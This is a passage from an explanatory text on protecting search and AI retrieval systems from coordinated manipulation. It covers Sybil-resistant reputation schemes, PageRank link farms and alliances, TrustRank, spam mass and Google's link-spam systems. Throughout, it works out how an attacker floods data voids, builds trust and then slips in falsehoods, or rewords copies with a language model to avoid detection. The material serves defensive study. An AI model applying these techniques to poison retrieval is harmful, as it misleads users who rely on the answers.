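An attacker with five accounts can defeat the per-source cap, and most publishing platforms make accounts easy to open. The per-source rules are still worth having, because they stop one prolific site from filling a page and force an attacker to open multiple accounts, which someone may notice.

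The cohort ceiling needs only a reliable date for each source, so nobody has to find out which accounts belong together. But three bad documents can change an answer, so the ceiling protects the answer only if the method that combines the documents can withstand that many.

A cap of three new documents in every ten retrieved is weakest in a data void, where the system may not find seven older documents to fill the other places. If the system fills those places with new documents, the cap no longer limits them. If it leaves them empty, the three new documents may still be all the model reads, and an attacker may have written all three.

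### How a flood crowds out newcomers

Honest newcomers have to share the cohort's places with the attacker. Suppose the ceiling is g places, and one honest new document competes with f documents from a flood. If they all have the same chance of a place, and there are at least g of them, the honest document's chance is

g / (f + 1)

If a ceiling limits new sources to three of the ten retrieved places, and an honest new document is as likely to rank highly as each flood document, its chance of being retrieved is 50% against five flood documents, 7% against 40 and 0.3% against 1,000. If the flood documents score higher than the honest one, three of them are enough to shut it out. Without the ceiling, the honest document would compete for all ten places. The ceiling therefore limits the harm to the answer but makes it easier to keep an honest new source out of the results.

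If the retired engineer's page warns that the parts dealer's seal leaks, the dealer may want to keep that warning out of the results. Publishing three dull pages about the same pump from new domains could do this, even if nobody believes them.

A daily cap on documents from new sources can also delay legitimate ones. If a system indexes 1,000 such documents a day and a flood puts 20,000 in the queue, a legitimate document that arrives just afterwards waits 20 days.

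A ceiling on new sources also stops applying once they no longer count as new. If "new" means less than 30 days old, an attacker can avoid the ceiling by opening forty accounts a month early. The operator could instead keep each source under a ceiling until it has built a good record, and then raise the ceiling gradually. That requires a rule for how much influence to allow a source with a good record.

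### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a cap on raters' influence in recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Attackers open fake accounts on these systems to promote or bury particular items. Their 2008 paper, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describes the method as combining ideas from prediction markets, which reward people for the change they make to a shared forecast, and from some learning algorithms, which adjust each participant's influence over time.

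The limiter works separately for each target, which is one user or a group of users who receive the same recommendations. Let p be the current prediction, between 0 and 1, that the target will find an item good. Let q be the prediction the system would make if it applied the next rating in full. The following steps use squared error to measure how wrong a prediction is.

1. Every rater starts with a reputation R = c/n. The operator chooses n, the number of fake identities to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate from them.
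2. When a rating arrives, the system moves the prediction only part of the way towards q. The new prediction is p + w(q − p), where w is R or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. The next rater's rating starts from this new prediction.
4. Once the target reports the true outcome y (1 for good, 0 for bad), the rater's reputation changes by w[(y − p)² − (y − q)²].

The change in step 4 is positive if q was closer to the truth than p, and negative if it was further away. A rater can lose at most w, which is never more than R, so reputation cannot fall below zero.

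The damage is bounded because squared error is convex. Moving a prediction a fraction w of the way towards a bad one does at most w times the harm of moving it the whole way. A rater's harmful ratings therefore never do more damage than the reputation they use up, and helpful ratings reduce the error by at least the reputation they earn. Over all items, an identity can do net damage of at most its starting reputation, c/n, so n identities can do at most c in total.

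Resnick and Sami call a system with this property (n, c)-robust. Their guarantee requires mild technical assumptions about the attack, but it holds for any number or proportion of honest raters. Their system also gives raters a reason to be honest, since they gain the most influence by making the predictions accurate.

### A small example

Suppose the pump company uses the limiter to predict which repair tips will work. It sets n = 100 and c = 1, so every rater starts with a reputation of 0.01. The prediction for each tip starts at 0.5.

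The retired engineer rates tips he knows are good. At full strength, each of his ratings would move the prediction to 0.9. When a tip works, his reputation grows by w(0.25 − 0.01), which is 24% of his current reputation as long as that reputation is below 1.

| Accurate ratings so far | Reputation | Prediction after his next rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.534 |
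| 15 | 0.252 | 0.601 |
| 20 | 0.739 | 0.795 |
| 22 | 1.136 | 0.900 |

He has almost no effect at first, but his ratings count in full after 22 successes.

The dealer now opens forty accounts and has each one push the prediction for a false tip about his seal towards 1. Together they raise it from 0.5 to 0.67. This increases the squared error by 0.19, well below the 0.4 that forty accounts can add in total. When the seal leaks, their combined reputation drops from 0.40 to 0.14, so their next attempt will have less effect.

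The accounts also cannot build reputation quickly by agreeing with others. If earlier raters have moved a good tip to 0.9, an account that would move it to 0.95 gains 0.75% instead of 24%.

The protection depends on the choice of n. A thousand accounts would start with a combined reputation of 10, ten times the damage the company had decided to tolerate. They could push the first false tip almost to 1.

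### What honest raters lose

The limiter discards most of the engineer's information until his ratings have proved accurate. The total extra error this causes across all the items an honest rater rates grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

| n/c | Accurate ratings before full influence | Total extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 14.0 |

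Defending against a hundred times as many fake accounts means a user must rate about 21 more items before gaining much influence. That is a small burden for someone who rates hundreds of items, but a person who knows about one pump and rates ten tips gains little influence at any of these settings.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that any (n, c)-robust system, like the limiter, must in the worst case discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with log(n/c). A better algorithm could therefore reduce this loss by at most a constant factor.

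The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 accounts guess by tossing a coin, about one will get its first ten ratings right, and among a million accounts, about one will get its first 20 right. A system that gives full influence to anyone with ten correct ratings will therefore give it to some guessers. If the system limits their influence, it must also limit that of an expert with the same record. A system robust against an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to discard everything genuine raters contribute.

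The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker may also be able to submit a rating that misleads the system about later items. Resnick and Sami left this problem open, but they consider it a greater danger in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because the algorithm is usually well known and an attacker can work out how it will respond.

### A good record and one falsehood

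The dealer can move the prediction further with one account that builds a reputation first than with forty that recommend his seal immediately. He uses the account to give 22 accurate ratings on lubricants and bolts, which raises its reputation to 1.14, and then recommends his seal. The prediction moves from 0.5 to 1, and the squared error rises by 0.75.

This does not break the bound, because his accurate ratings had already reduced the error by more than 1.1. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage over all items because this lets the system give informative raters more influence over time. They contrast this with a voting proposal by Wagman and Conitzer, which limits how far one identity can move any single outcome. Net damage is a sensible measure for films but not for pump seals, because good advice on lubricants does not compensate a customer whose pump floods the cellar after bad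 advice on seals.

An operator could adapt the limiter by counting errors on some questions more heavily. If an error about a safety-critical part counts as ten ordinary errors, w becomes R/10 for those questions, capped at 1. The dealer's account would then move the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.56, and it would need 59 accurate ratings on ordinary questions for full influence. But the operator has to know in advance which questions have higher stakes, and the dealer may find one the operator missed.

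Accurate ratings may also be easy to produce. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* (2009) that an attacker who knows which items will soon be popular can exploit schemes that reward the earliest voters. His fake accounts vote first and take credit for information that honest voters would have supplied anyway. In a document collection, he could watch a manufacturer's website and republish each new manual before the system's crawler finds the original.

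### DSybil: no credit for unnecessary help

Yu and colleagues responded by designing DSybil, a system that recommends items such as news stories to one user, whom they call Alice. Other people can vote for a story but not against it, and each voter starts with no trust. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a set threshold, the story is "overwhelming", and DSybil recommends it. If no story reaches the threshold, DSybil picks one at random. Its next step depends on Alice's verdict on the story.

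| Alice's verdict | The story was overwhelming | The story was a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No change | Voters with no trust share a fixed starting amount, and then all the voters' trust doubles |
| Bad | The voters' trust halves | The voters' trust halves |

The top left cell matters most. If DSybil rewarded every correct vote, an attacker's M accounts could all vote for good stories until each had enough trust to make a story overwhelming by itself. Each account could then push one bad story on Alice, so she would see about M bad stories. Under DSybil's actual rule, the number grows only with log M.

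The drawback is that honest voters also go unrewarded when a good story becomes overwhelming, and attackers can cause this by adding their own votes. Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack, and their bound on bad recommendations accounts for it.

A trial period works badly. If new accounts must vote for ten good stories before their votes count, an attacker can cast those ten votes and then cheat. The ten votes never help users, because the system ignored them when they were cast. The same objection applies to an ageing rule that hides a source while it builds up a record.

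The expected number of bad recommendations Alice receives over her whole time with the system is at most proportional to D log M, where M is the largest number of Sybil votes on any one story. D is the smallest number of honest users with Alice's taste whose combined votes cover a set share of the good stories, such as 60%. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

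This guarantee requires several things:

- Alice has to report after each story whether it was good.
- A reasonable share of the stories on offer must be good, since DSybil sometimes picks at random.
- Some active honest voters must share her taste, so that D is small.
- Something must limit M. Yu and colleagues suggest a one-minute computational puzzle per account each week, once votes on a story pass a threshold such as a billion.

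DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of Sybil identities over time, but it assumes a limit on how many can vote for the same story, and the harm still grows with the logarithm of that limit. DSybil is therefore consistent with Resnick and Sami's result.

To check whether D is small in practice, the researchers used a year of votes from the news site Digg, covering 36,103 stories with an average of 1,239 votes each. Even if only 1% of users shared Alice's taste, fewer than five of them together had voted for 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, about 240 would have been needed. The difference comes from a few people who vote on a very large number of stories.

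The researchers then calculated the worst case for a user, Alice, who reads 20 stories a day, chosen from 100 good and 100 bad ones. With ten billion Sybil votes on a story, at most about 12% of her recommendations would be bad, or about 6% if she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began. Choosing at random would give 50%. The 12% and 6% figures are theoretical upper limits, and the bad stories were invented because the Digg data contained only positive votes. In simulations without an attack, 1.3% of the recommendations were bad.

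In this analysis, the harm depends much more on how often honest users vote than on how many of them there are. It falls to about a tenth if they vote ten times as often, but only slightly if there are ten times as many of them with the same habits. A system of this kind therefore depends on a few sources that contribute constantly, and gains little from a thousand experts who each publish once.

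### SumUp: votes that travel along trust links

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that counts votes within a network of people who vouch for one another. One trusted person, or the site itself, acts as the collector. A vote counts only if it can reach the collector through a chain of trust links, and each link can carry only a limited number of votes.

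SumUp lets links near the vote collector carry more votes, because the collector has only a few links of its own and they would soon be full if each carried one vote. The collector hands out roughly as many tickets as the expected number of honest votes, giving them to the people it trusts. Each person keeps one ticket and divides the rest among the people further out. A link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that passed along it, so links beyond the point where the tickets run out can carry only one.

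An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but all their votes must pass through the links he has obtained from honest members. If he has forty accounts and two honest members vouch for him, he gets about two votes.

In simulations on YouTube's and Flickr's social networks and an artificial one, SumUp limited the attacker to about one vote per link, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. When less than 1% of them voted, it collected over 90% of the honest votes. SybilLimit, an earlier system that admits accounts instead of counting votes, let through about 30 bogus votes per link on the YouTube network.

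These results assume that links from honest people are hard to obtain, that honest people are well connected, that only a small share of them vote on any one item, and that the attacker is not close to the collector. Tran and colleagues also tested a case that breaks the last assumption, in which one of the collector's four links led to the attacker. The attacker could at first cast 800 votes against 400 honest voters. After the collector had reported the bogus votes once, he could cast only 97, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90% of his links.

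SumUp uses feedback only to punish. Correct votes earn no extra voting power, so an attacker cannot build it up with accurate advice and then use it to support a lie, but honest experts cannot build it up either. An attacker with two votes can also use both on every item until someone reports him.

Trust links are probably not hard to obtain on many sites, where people readily follow strangers. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu (2016) argue in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* that methods which limit the damage per link miss a simple class of Sybil attacks. SumUp also gives ordinary members a reason to create false accounts, because a person with three incoming links may get three votes by linking extra identities to his own.

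Tran and colleagues applied SumUp to old votes on Digg, with the site's founder as the collector. On about 800 popular articles, it collected less than half of the votes. They inspected 30 of these articles and found no obvious sign of attack in 15. In another ten, over 30% of the votes came from accounts opened on the day the article was submitted, though an author's friends might also sign up to support him. Articles with a lower share of collected votes also tended to receive more negative votes after they became popular, which is a better check on SumUp's results.

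### Feedback that comes late or never

In a document collection, a source could act as a rater, and each of its documents would count as a rating of the claims it supports. The outcome would be whether those claims turned out to be true. A recommender can learn the outcome as soon as a user has read a story, but a search system may have to wait until an event tests the claim, such as a seal leaking, and someone reports it.

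The limiter's bound depends on settling each rating before the same reputation counts again. If outcomes take a month to learn, an account with a reputation of 0.01 might influence 500 answers in the meantime and do up to 500 times the damage the limiter is meant to allow. The operator could prevent this by setting aside the reputation at stake until the outcome is known.

Locking up the reputation behind each answer until that answer is checked would restore the bound, but it would also slow the rise of honest sources. In the pump example, the engineer's reputation could grow by at most 24% a month, however many answers used his pages, because he would have to divide the same small reputation among them. The 22 steps to full influence would take 22 months. Reputation behind answers that nobody checks would stay locked up. If the operator released it after a while, attackers could target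 every unchecked question without risking their reputation.

Mistaken verdicts slow the growth of the engineer's reputation further. When someone wrongly reports that one of his tips failed, his reputation falls to 44% of its previous value, and he needs about four successes to recover. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, he typically needs about 41 ratings instead of 22. If more than about 21% are wrong, his reputation tends to shrink even though he is always right.

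Some verdicts may be dishonest. In the original scheme, a target who lies about an outcome mainly spoils his own recommendations. But a search engine would have to pool reports from many users to get enough of them, and the dealer could then report that correct answers had failed. Resnick and Sami leave how to combine information from several targets safely as a question for future research.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a guarantee that may need less feedback. It considers people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. In its main example, a game, players can barely tell whether someone has done them a favour, but the protocol still limits the damage from each malicious user. However, the protocol protects the people who take part in the exchanges, and a search user who receives one wrong answer may never return to benefit from what the system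 learns.

An operator could also judge sources without asking users. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (2008) describes a method for collaborative sites in which authors gain reputation if their text survives later edits and lose it if others reverse their changes. One person with several accounts could manipulate earlier versions of the method. The 2008 version resists this by making use of the public record of edits. Survival is some evidence of accuracy on a busy page, but on a rarely read page, such as one about an obsolete pump, false text may survive because nobody has read it.

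### Weights that a language model can use

The limiter also assumes that the system can give a rating 1% of its normal effect. A recommender can do this by moving a number slightly, but a language model that reads a document may adopt its claim entirely. Multiplying the document's relevance score by 0.01 would remove it from the results.

A lottery could achieve the intended effect. A document whose source has a weight of 0.01 would be eligible for retrieval 1% of the time, so on average it would do at most 1% of the damage it could do with a guaranteed place, and the bound on total damage would also hold on average. But two people who ask the same question could get different answers, and the lottery would not reduce the harm to a user who received the false one.

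The operator also has to work out how much each document improved or worsened the answer, by generating the answer again without that document and comparing both versions with the outcome. With five documents per answer, this takes up to five extra runs, but only for answers whose outcome is known.

A closed corpus suits these schemes better than the open web. The pump company knows who wrote each file, its technicians ask similar questions repeatedly, and its work orders record whether a repair lasted. It could reasonably run a limiter for advice on common parts. For rare parts it would have too few outcomes, so it would have to rely on a cohort ceiling or a human check instead.

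A web search engine has far more sources and much less reliable information about outcomes. SumUp needs information about only a few outcomes, but it also needs a network of trust that an attacker cannot easily join. The closest equivalent on the web is the links between sites, which anyone can create.

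## Link farms and trust passed through links

A search engine that ranked pages only by counting the links to them would put whoever made the most pages at the top. PageRank, the link score Google has used since its launch, gives more weight to links from pages that score highly. A link from an unknown page adds very little, but an attacker can still raise a page's score by creating thousands of unknown pages that link to it.

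### PageRank

A page's score is the share of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on it. At each step the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. The number c, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. For a page i,

p(i) = c · Σ p(j)/out(j) + (1 − c)/N

The sum covers every page j that links to i, out(j) is the number of links on page j, and N is the number of pages on the web. Each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to.

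The second term comes from the random jumps, and every page receives it. If all the scores add up to 1, the average is 1/N, so a page with no incoming links still has 15% of the average score.

A link farm is a set of pages built to link to a target page and raise its rank. The farm collects the 15% from each of its pages and passes most of it to the target. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that extra pages on a web server cost almost nothing, and that some spammers avoid hosting fees by using free blogs.

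### What a farm of k pages gains

Suppose the parts dealer makes k pages that link only to his page about the pump seal, and that page links back to all of them. Let λ be the score that reaches his page from outside the farm. Each farm page receives an equal part of the target's score, plus the constant term:

p_farm = c · p_target/k + (1 − c)/N

The target receives λ, the damped scores of all k pages, and the constant term:

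p_target = λ + c · k · p_farm + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second and solving gives

p_target = [λ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) give the same formula in *Link Spam Alliances*, except that they write cλ because they measure the outside score before damping. They also prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

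With c = 0.85 and no outside links, 10,000 farm pages give the target about 4,600 times the average page's score, or roughly 30,000 times what it would have with no incoming links. Much of the gain comes from the target's links back to the farm. Part of the score the target passes through these links returns to it two steps later, which multiplies its total by 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6. Without them, the target would reach only 1,275 times the average.

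The gain grows in proportion to the number of pages in the farm. A search engine can weaken the farm by scoring whole sites instead of pages, so that 10,000 pages on one host count once. But if each hostname counts as a site, the dealer can get around this by creating thousands of hostnames under one domain. The formula assumes that the search engine has indexed every farm page, so limiting how many new hosts it crawls and removing near-copies both reduce the farm's effect.

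One link from a high-scoring outside page can replace many farm pages. If a page with 1,000 times the average score has 20 links, one of them to the dealer's page, that link passes on 42.5 times the average score. Links back and forth within the farm raise this gain to 153 times the average, the same gain as from 333 extra farm pages. Thirty such links would add as much to his score as the whole farm of 10,000 pages.

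### Farms that join together

Two spammers can each raise their target page's score by linking the two targets to each other and removing the targets' links back to the farm pages. If each spammer has 10,000 farm pages, each target's score rises from 4,595 to 8,501 times the average without any new pages.

The extra score comes from the farm pages, which do not need it because nobody is meant to visit them. In a standalone farm, the links back return score to the target but leave more than half of the farm's total on the farm pages. Once the two targets link only to each other, the farm pages keep just their 15% and the targets share the rest.

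Having every farm page link to both targets works less well. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that each target then gets the average of their two former scores, so the owner of the larger farm is worse off.

They also consider ten farms, ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 pages in steps of 1,000. Their formulas give the following scores for the smallest and largest farms, again as multiples of the average page's score.

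| How the targets link to each other | Target of the smallest farm | Target of the largest farm |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (each links back to its own farm) | 460 | 4,595 |
| In a ring, each linking to one other | 3,584 | 4,322 |
| Each linking to all the others | 4,152 | 5,200 |

In a ring of ten link farms, the owner of the largest farm would do better alone, so he might leave or charge the others. If every farm's target page instead links to every other target page, all ten owners gain. Existing members then benefit from admitting another farm only if it is at least slightly larger than their current average.

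These links also make the group easier to find. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a test that divides a group's total PageRank by the amount it receives from outside. For targets that link only to one another, the ratio approaches 1/(1 − c), or about 6.7. But bloggers who often cite one another can also have a high ratio, so a person still has to look at the pages.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a practitioner raised a more basic objection at the time, that good link spammers no longer connected their own pages and instead gathered links from as many other pages as they could. The objection holds arithmetically if those other pages have decent scores, since thirty good links have the same effect as 10,000 farm pages.

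### Why scores that treat all pages alike fail

PageRank depends only on the pattern of links. If all the pages swapped names but kept their links, the scores would stay in the same places. Mathematicians call a reputation function with this property symmetric. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, meaning that nobody can improve his standing by creating false identities. (The result leaves aside trivial functions, such as one that gives everyone the same score.)

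Suppose an attacker copies every page on the web and links the copies to one another exactly as the originals are linked. The copy of a famous newspaper's home page then has the same position among the copies as the real one has among the originals. A symmetric function must give both pages the same score, however it uses the links. A link farm achieves part of this effect with far fewer pages.

A search engine can avoid the result by choosing some pages as trusted seeds and measuring trust outwards from them. A copy of a seed is not a seed, so the copies have no trust until a page on the real web links to one of them.

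Using seeds does not make every function Sybil-proof, and Cheng and Friedman give further conditions based on paths and flows through the network. SumUp's limits on how many votes each link can carry are a method of this kind. PageRank does not quite meet the standard even when all the random jumps go to seeds. The constant term then disappears from the farm's equations, which leaves

p_target = λ / (1 − c²)

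Here λ is the trust that arrives from outside. The dealer can still multiply it by 3.6 by making one extra page and linking it to and from his target. But the formula no longer depends on the number of farm pages, so the other 9,999 gain him nothing.

### TrustRank

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) used links to extend a small number of human judgements about sites to the rest of the web. They assumed that good sites seldom link to bad ones, and tested the method on 31 million websites from the search engine AltaVista's index.

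A seed site is most useful if many other sites can be reached from it, so the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed and took the 25,000 highest-scoring sites. Many were spam, partly because spammers had copied a whole web directory to obtain its outgoing links. The researchers removed sites that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900, and inspected the top 1,250 by hand.

Only 178 sites became seeds. The researchers chose sites where an identifiable institution or company controlled the content, because these seemed less likely to deteriorate.

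TrustRank then divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds and passes it along links:

t(i) = c · Σ t(j)/out(j) + (1 − c) · d(i)

The value of d(i) is 1/178 for a seed and zero for every other site. The researchers repeated the calculation 20 times with c = 0.85. Damping reduces trust with each link, and a site with many outgoing links passes less trust to each site it links to.

To test the scores, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group. They could classify 748 of the resulting 1,000 sites, and 135 of those were spam.

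Almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers divided the sites into groups of the same sizes by TrustRank, the top five groups had virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group moved down seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank was less helpful further down the ranking. Of the sampled sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Of all the good sites in the sample, 45% ranked below those groups. One of the researchers judged the sites himself, having studied how search-company experts identified spam, but he knew what the method was meant to achieve.

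The choice of seeds can favour some topics over others, since a topic with few seeds receives little trust. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) uses separate seeds for each topic, and its best version reduced spam among top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with TrustRank.

### The first trusted link

In the AltaVista data, 13.2 million sites, or 43%, had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave a score of zero to all of these except seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this critical, because sites with no incoming links ranked low anyway. In a data void, however, an unlinked page may be the only match for a query.

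The retired engineer cannot solve this by publishing more. Even if he adds 50 excellent pages that link to his first one, they have no trust to pass on. The method treats his site the same as an unlinked farm because it has no evidence about either.

Trust also falls sharply with distance from a seed. Suppose one of the 178 seeds receives no trust from other sites and has 50 outgoing links. A new site it links to receives 444 times the trust it would get if trust were divided equally among all 31 million sites. If each site along the chain also has 50 outgoing links, a site two links from the seed receives 7.6 times an equal share, and a site three links away receives 0.13 times an equal share.

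If a plumbing college is a seed and links to the engineer's page, the page gets a good score immediately. A link from a hobbyist's page three links away from the college adds almost nothing, even if the recommendation is sincere. The same calculation limits the dealer, who needs either a link from a page close to a seed or many links from pages further out.

### Spam mass

TrustRank finds good sites but does not show whether a site with a high PageRank owes it to a farm. Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues (2006), in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation*, compare two scores to find out. The method works as follows:

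1. Calculate ordinary PageRank, p, for every site.
2. Collect a large core of sites known to be good.
3. Calculate PageRank again with random jumps only to the core, which gives a second score, p′.
4. Calculate the relative spam mass, (p − p′)/p.

The result estimates how much of a site's score comes from outside the good part of the web. With 10,000 farm pages and one good outside link of the kind described above, the dealer's p is 4,748 times the average and his p′ is about 153 times the average, so his relative spam mass is 0.97. A page whose whole score comes from good sites should have a relative spam mass near zero.

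A good page outside the core may still look suspicious, because no core contains every good site. The 2006 version partly corrects for this by raising the core's total weight to match the estimated share of the web that is good. Checking only pages with a high PageRank is also sensible, since a page with a very low score has gained little from spam.

An early test used the same AltaVista data as TrustRank. It flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large link farms. The 2006 test used a Yahoo graph of 73.3 million hosts, about half a million of them in the core, and identified tens of thousands of heavy users of link spam.

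Some of the false alarms in the second test came from honest communities that the core barely covered, including Brazilian blogs and Polish sites. A search engine that automatically demoted flagged sites would have pushed down good pages because of where their authors lived. Adding suitable sites to the core can correct such an error, but only after someone notices it.

Spam mass also misses targets that get most of their score from good sites. If the dealer replaces his link farm with 30 links from good sites, his score hardly changes but his relative mass drops almost to zero.

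### SybilRank

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to social network accounts. Its system, SybilRank, uses friendships in place of links between pages. It assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real people, even if they have many with one another.

In SybilRank, the operator picks some accounts that staff have confirmed to be real and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. If this continued long enough, trust would spread through the fake accounts too, and each account's share would depend only on its number of friends. SybilRank therefore stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts, before much trust has crossed the few friendships between real and fake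 users.

It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result. The division means a real person with three friends can score about as well as one with three hundred. Staff check the lowest-scoring accounts first.

The researchers tried SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of those found by Tuenti's existing method, which relied on user reports. SybilRank saved staff a great deal of checking, but the test doesn't show how many fake accounts were outside those 200,000.

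Under the researchers' assumptions, the number of fake accounts that rank above real ones is at most proportional to g log n, where g is the number of friendships between real and fake users and n is the number of accounts. As with SumUp, the guarantee is weak on a network where people readily accept friend requests from strangers.

SybilRank could help a search engine that counts accounts as sources, but it needs the list of friendships, which normally only the platform has. A search engine that crawls a forum's public pages could not run the method on the forum's members.

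### Links from trusted pages

Once a search engine measures trust from seeds, farm pages alone have little value, so an attacker needs links from sites that already have trust. One direct way to get them is to buy them. A link the dealer buys from a trade magazine gives his page the same score as a link from an editor who admired his seal. The price varies with the magazine's standing, so this defence at least makes the attacker pay for trust.

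Hacked sites can provide links without their owners' consent. An attacker who can only publish through ordinary channels cannot break into sites, but he may buy links from someone who has done so, perhaps without knowing how the seller obtained them.

An attacker can also leave links in comments and forum posts. Gyöngyi and colleagues give unmoderated message boards as an example of how a good site comes to link to a bad one. A site owner can label such links "nofollow" to ask search engines not to treat them as endorsements. Google has since added "ugc" for links that users post and "sponsored" for paid links. It treats all three labels as hints, so it can still use a marked link.

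A comment link may have little effect even without a label, because a page's PageRank is divided among all its links. If a page has 1,000 times the average PageRank, each link passes on 42.5 times the average when the page has 20 links, but only 1.7 times when it has 500. However, a spammer can post thousands of comment links automatically, and their effects add up if the search engine counts them all.

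An expired domain keeps its incoming links, so a seed-based method still passes trust to whoever buys it, unless the search engine discounts the old links.

The dealer might also earn links honestly. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", useful pages that attract genuine links and contain hidden links to spam. The dealer could publish a good guide to pump maintenance for this purpose, and people would link to it because it is worth reading. Link analysis cannot identify this as abuse until the site links to something bad.

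### Google's link-spam systems

Google's guide to its ranking systems says that PageRank has changed a great deal since the company began but is still part of its core ranking systems. Google has not published the current formula. Several sources suggest that it now measures scores from chosen seeds:

- The internal documentation that leaked in 2024 lists a score called PageRank-NearestSeeds and describes it as the production version.
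- Notes of an interview with a Google engineer, an exhibit in the U.S. antitrust case, describe PageRank as a signal relating to distance from a known good source.
- Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, analyse a version called Min-PPR, which they say Google uses. It takes the lowest of several PageRank scores, each measured from a different starting point.

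These descriptions may refer to different formulas or periods, but in each one the score depends on where the measurement starts. Farach-Colton and colleagues judge ranking methods by how well they resist spam and how little they distort the ranking, and prove that Min-PPR does well on both. Under Min-PPR, a page needs a reasonable score from every starting point, so an attacker who gets a link near only one of them gains little. An honest page that is well known in only one community could rank low for the same reason.

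Google also looks for links created to manipulate rankings. Its spam policies prohibit buying or selling links for that purpose, excessive link exchanges, automated link creation, and forum comments with links worded to improve a page's rank. The policies allow advertising links if the site labels them.

Google's main system against link spam is SpamBrain, which uses machine learning. In announcing a link-spam update in December 2022, Google said that SpamBrain could detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. The update was meant to cancel any benefit these links had given a site.

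Ignoring a bad link is safer than penalising the page it leads to. If bad links lowered a page's rank, the dealer could point his farm at the engineer's page and bury the warning that his seal leaks. But when Google only ignores the links, the dealer loses no more than he paid for them, so he can try again. Google's staff can still take manual action against sites that break the rules.

Google does not publish how often SpamBrain misses bought links or rejects legitimate ones. Outsiders can't easily measure this either, because a link that Google ignores looks the same as one it counts.

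### What AI search inherits

An AI search service benefits from link scores only as far as the search system behind it uses them. Google's AI features draw on pages in its ordinary index, so they should exclude spam that Google has kept out of that index. If a service gets its results from Google or Bing, those companies' link analysis also influences the ranking it receives, even if it cannot obtain the scores.

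FastSearch, the quicker retrieval system behind Google's Gemini models, may depend less on links. The court in the antitrust case found that it relies on RankEmbed, which learns from search logs and human assessors' ratings. The findings do not establish how much weight, if any, FastSearch gives to links. A service that reranks results with its own language model may also change an order that links helped to set.

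Even a full set of link scores would have little effect in a data void, where so few pages match a query that one with almost no trust can still rank in the top five. A user might never scroll to the fifth result, but a language model usually receives it along with the first. An operator could exclude such pages by setting a minimum trust score, but this would also exclude every honest page that no trusted source has linked to.

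Posts on well-known platforms don't need their own inbound links if the search engine gives them credit for their host. This may partly explain why the Fudan researchers' posts on favoured platforms did much better than those on their self-hosted site.

Links seldom help in a closed corpus. Support tickets and repair notes rarely cite one another, and the person who submits a document usually controls any links in it. The pump company could start from its approved manuals and give some trust to the documents those manuals cite, but most of its files, including all the tickets, would then have a trust score of zero.

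## Detecting coordinated publication

A cap on each source fails when the parts dealer runs forty of them. If the operator can work out that one person controls all forty, the operator can apply a single cap to the whole group. Links within a link farm are one clue to common control, but sources run by the same person often share other features too.

| Shared feature | What the operator compares | Innocent explanation | How an attacker can hide it |
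|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | The wording of documents | Syndicated news, quotations, standard legal text | Reword each copy with a language model |
| Synchronised posting | When sources post about the same subjects | A news event or product launch | Spread the posts over several weeks |
| Abrupt change of topic | A source's new documents and its old ones | A new job, hobby or owner | Buy accounts that already cover many subjects, as the Fudan researchers' vendor had |
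| Common ownership or hosting | Registration details, server addresses, advertising codes | A large hosting firm, or one web designer with many clients | Use separate hosts and private registration |

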